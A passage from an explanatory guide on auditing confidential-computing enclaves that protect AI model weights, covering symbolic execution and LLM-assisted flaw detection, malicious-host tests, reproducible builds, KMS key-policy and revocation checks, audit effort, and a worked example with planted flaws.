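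#### Symbolic execution

Symbolic execution treats an input as an unknown, like *x* in an equation, and calculates which values would lead the program to a particular line. It can find an overflow that random tests might miss, such as one that occurs only when a length exceeds 512.

Two such tools examine SGX enclaves. Guardian, by Antonino and Wołoszyn, divides an enclave's execution into phases and checks that the enclave uses untrusted memory only when the current phase allows it. Pandora, which Fritz Alder, Jo Van Bulck and colleagues published in 2024, analyses the same binary that attestation measures, so it can find errors in the runtime that never appear in the developer's source code. However, neither tool was designed for a confidential virtual machine with a full operating system, and neither can check whether a KMS policy is sensible. Large programs also have too many paths for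 symbolic execution to explore them all.

#### Language models

Symbolic execution of a trusted application normally requires a complete TEE set-up. SymTEE, which Ma and colleagues published in 2026, avoids this by using a language model, GPT-5. SymTEE first searches for memory copies that seem to lack a length check. GPT-5 then writes stand-ins for the missing TEE functions and a small test program, and a symbolic execution tool called KLEE looks for an input that makes the test fail.

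SymTEE found 24 of 26 flaws, at an average cost of about $0.05 each. It missed the other two in the initial search, before the code reached GPT-5, so a newer model would not have caught them. SymTEE reportedly raised no false alarms, but all 26 cases contained a flaw, so the test provides little evidence of how it handles code without flaws.

In the team's example, the stand-in for the copy function does nothing, and the test fails if the input is long and a "checked" flag is off. The result therefore depends on whether GPT-5 sets the flag in the right place, and KLEE never detects an actual overflow. A reviewer should read the generated test before accepting its result.

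Ma and colleagues built TEERepair (2026) to fix the three kinds of flaw that DITING detects. It starts from templates for secure code, and a language model fills in details such as the size of a buffer. TEERepair fixed 78 of 89 flaws (87.6%). The team also submitted five fixes to real projects, whose maintainers had accepted two by publication. TEERepair checks its patches with automatically generated test programs and an existing detector of these flaws, which could miss the same cases as DITING. A developer should review the patches like any other new code.

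For the 2 TB model, a reviewer could write new CodeQL rules that trace the data key from the KMS reply to every log, file and network connection. The reviewer could then test the rules by planting a few leaks in a copy of the code. If the scan misses one of them, finding no leaks in the rest of the code is only weak evidence that there are none.

### Testing with a misbehaving host

Hess and colleagues tested WhatsApp's virtual machines with modified hypervisors, configuration disks and startup file systems. They also used fuzzing, which sends a program large numbers of malformed inputs to see whether it fails. A reviewer of the inference server could run tests like these:

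- Leave out one part of the attestation evidence at a time.
- Change, rename or swap each file that the host supplies.
- Answer a request for 100 bytes with 5,000.
- Alter one byte of the encrypted weights, then supply a complete older version.
- Set the clock back a month.
- Interrupt the key release halfway and replay an earlier reply.

Each test should change only one thing, so that a failure points to a particular missing check. The reviewer should also run the server with good inputs, because a server that refuses everything would pass every test that expects a refusal. For a length limit, Ma and colleagues tested values below, at and above the limit, which also catches off-by-one errors.

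A server passes only if the reviewer confirms that it stopped before requesting the key or using the bad data. An error message is not enough, because the server may report the problem and carry on, as WhatsApp's did after a failed file check. The reviewer should also search for the dummy key after these tests, since they trigger error handlers that rarely run otherwise.

### Checking that the image matches the source

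Even a perfect review of the source code does not show that the finished image contains the same program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the build environment "an extremely fruitful target", because an attacker who controls it can insert code into the enclave that will decrypt the weights.

Hess and colleagues describe how this could have happened at WhatsApp. Engineers compiled the bootloader by hand and kept it in an internal storage bucket. A malicious engineer with access to the bucket could have replaced it with a version that compared only the first 4 bytes of a hash instead of all 32. The altered bootloader would have behaved normally in tests, and Meta would have approved its measurement in a routine update.

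The engineer could then have prepared a malicious startup file system and varied it until its hash began with the right 4 bytes. This takes about 4.3 billion attempts on average, which is feasible on an ordinary computer. Matching all 32 bytes would be impossible in practice.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three ways to check an image:

| Method | How it works | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
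| Reproducible build | Each party builds the image from the same source and compares the results | All parties may use the same compromised compiler or library |
| Binary comparison | An analyst uses a tool such as BinDiff to look for code in the program that the source does not explain | A small malicious change can hide among harmless differences |
| Shared third-party image | The parties adopt an image that an outside project has built and others have checked | Each user may assume that someone else did the checking |

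A reproducible build gives the clearest answer, because the measurements either match or differ. But every stage has to be reproducible, including compiling the program, building the container image and creating the final enclave package. Most of the deployments that Wilde and colleagues studied did not meet this requirement. Binary comparison is a reasonable fallback for a few small programs, but would be very laborious for a whole operating system with GPU drivers. A shared image spreads the work of checking over many users, but a single flaw then affects all of them.

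The build machine needs protection whichever method the developer chooses. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 demonstration in which enclave build tools were downloaded over an unencrypted web connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them. Malware can also survive in the saved template a company uses to create new build machines. Starting from an empty container and adding only the necessary libraries reduces outside code in the image.

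Hess and colleagues recommend that builds be automated and permanently logged, and that engineers from two independent teams approve each new measurement. One team is responsible for the code change, and the other confirms that the automated build produced the measurement from that code. Meta has since introduced automated builds that record where each program came from.

### Testing the key policy and revocation

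Reading the KMS policy can reveal an obvious mistake, but permissions often interact in unexpected ways. The reviewer should therefore request the dummy key from the approved enclave and then from systems that should not get it: the same enclave in debug mode, a retired version of it, another of the company's enclaves, and an ordinary server using an administrator's password.

Next, an administrator should try to change the policy without the second approver. This test has to include indirect routes, such as resetting the second approver's password, joining the group of approvers or restoring an old backup of the policy. The KMS log should record every attempt, including those that are refused.

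To rehearse revocation, the team pretends that version 1 has a serious flaw. It approves version 2, withdraws version 1 and tries to start version 1 again. It also measures how long a running copy of version 1 can keep renewing its access. Hess and colleagues advise preparing a response plan for each component, including AMD's firmware, so the team should repeat the exercise with an outdated firmware version.

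### How much work a thorough audit takes

The WhatsApp audits give a rough idea of the effort a review takes. In February 2025, six consultants from Trail of Bits spent two engineer-weeks on the design, six on the infrastructure and four on the application and virtual machine images. They later spent five engineer-days checking Meta's fixes. NCC Group spent 115 person-days, including time checking fixes, and used specialists in cryptography, hardware and AI. Counting five days to a week, the two firms spent about 180 person-days, or 36 working weeks for one person.

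An audit of a single inference server should take less time, because it has no phone apps or system for keeping users anonymous. But the way Trail of Bits divided its work suggests that the server's own code may be the smaller part of the audit. A developer who budgets only for a code review could easily miss problems in how the machine starts and proves its identity.

Even 180 days of review did not cover everything. Trail of Bits did not examine physical attacks or the firmware and drivers from AMD and NVIDIA, and it did not fully analyse the open-source software that ran the language model. Bakos Lang and colleagues at NCC Group also excluded the outside libraries that Meta's code depends on. Outside libraries that parse user requests need a separate review.

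Bakos Lang and colleagues also warn that Meta was still changing the code, so the version it released might differ from the one they reviewed. Auditors can address this by including the measurement of the reviewed image in their report, so that the KMS can approve only that measurement. The changes in every later version then need to be reviewed.

### A short review on a customer's premises

Suppose the developer is about to install the 2 TB model in a bank's server room. The bank's administrators control the host and store the encrypted weights, while the developer runs the KMS. To test the review, a colleague plants three flaws without telling the reviewer where they are.

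The first is a configuration file on the host's disk that sets the number of worker processes. While listing the inputs, the reviewer notices that no measurement or signature covers it. The program that reads the file also accepts the location of a plug-in. In the host test, the reviewer adds a harmless plug-in, and it runs inside the enclave while attestation still passes. The bank's administrators could have used a plug-in to copy the data key to their disk.

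The second flaw is an error handler that prints the arguments of any function that fails. The scan misses it because the line that prints them does not refer to a key. The reviewer then changes one byte of the encrypted weights. The decryption function correctly rejects them, but the error handler prints the function's arguments, including the dummy key, to a log that the host can read. The bank's administrators could have caused the same error, read the real key in the log, and decrypted the weights on their disks.

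The third flaw is in the KMS policy. The reviewer asks one of the developer's administrators to approve an unreviewed image without a second person's approval, and the KMS accepts the change. The administrator, or a thief with the administrator's account, could have released the key to a machine of their choice. The bank's staff could not have used this flaw without the administrator's help or login.

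| Planted flaw | Step that catches it | Operator who could have used it |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration file outside the measurement | Listing the inputs; the host test confirms it | The bank's administrators |
| Data key in an error log | The host test | The bank's administrators |
| KMS policy that one person can edit | The key policy check | The developer's KMS administrator |

The rebuild would have missed all three flaws because the second team would have reproduced the faulty error handler and the unsafe file loading exactly, and the KMS policy is not part of the image.

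The developer moves the settings into the measured image, restricts what error messages may contain and requires a second person to approve policy changes. The first two fixes produce a new image, so the reviewer repeats the scan, the host tests and the rebuild. The KMS still approves the faulty image because the reviewer needed that approval for the tests, and the bank has a copy of that image. Before anyone replaces the dummy key with the real one, the developer has to withdraw the approval and the reviewer has to confirm that the KMS rejects the faulty image.
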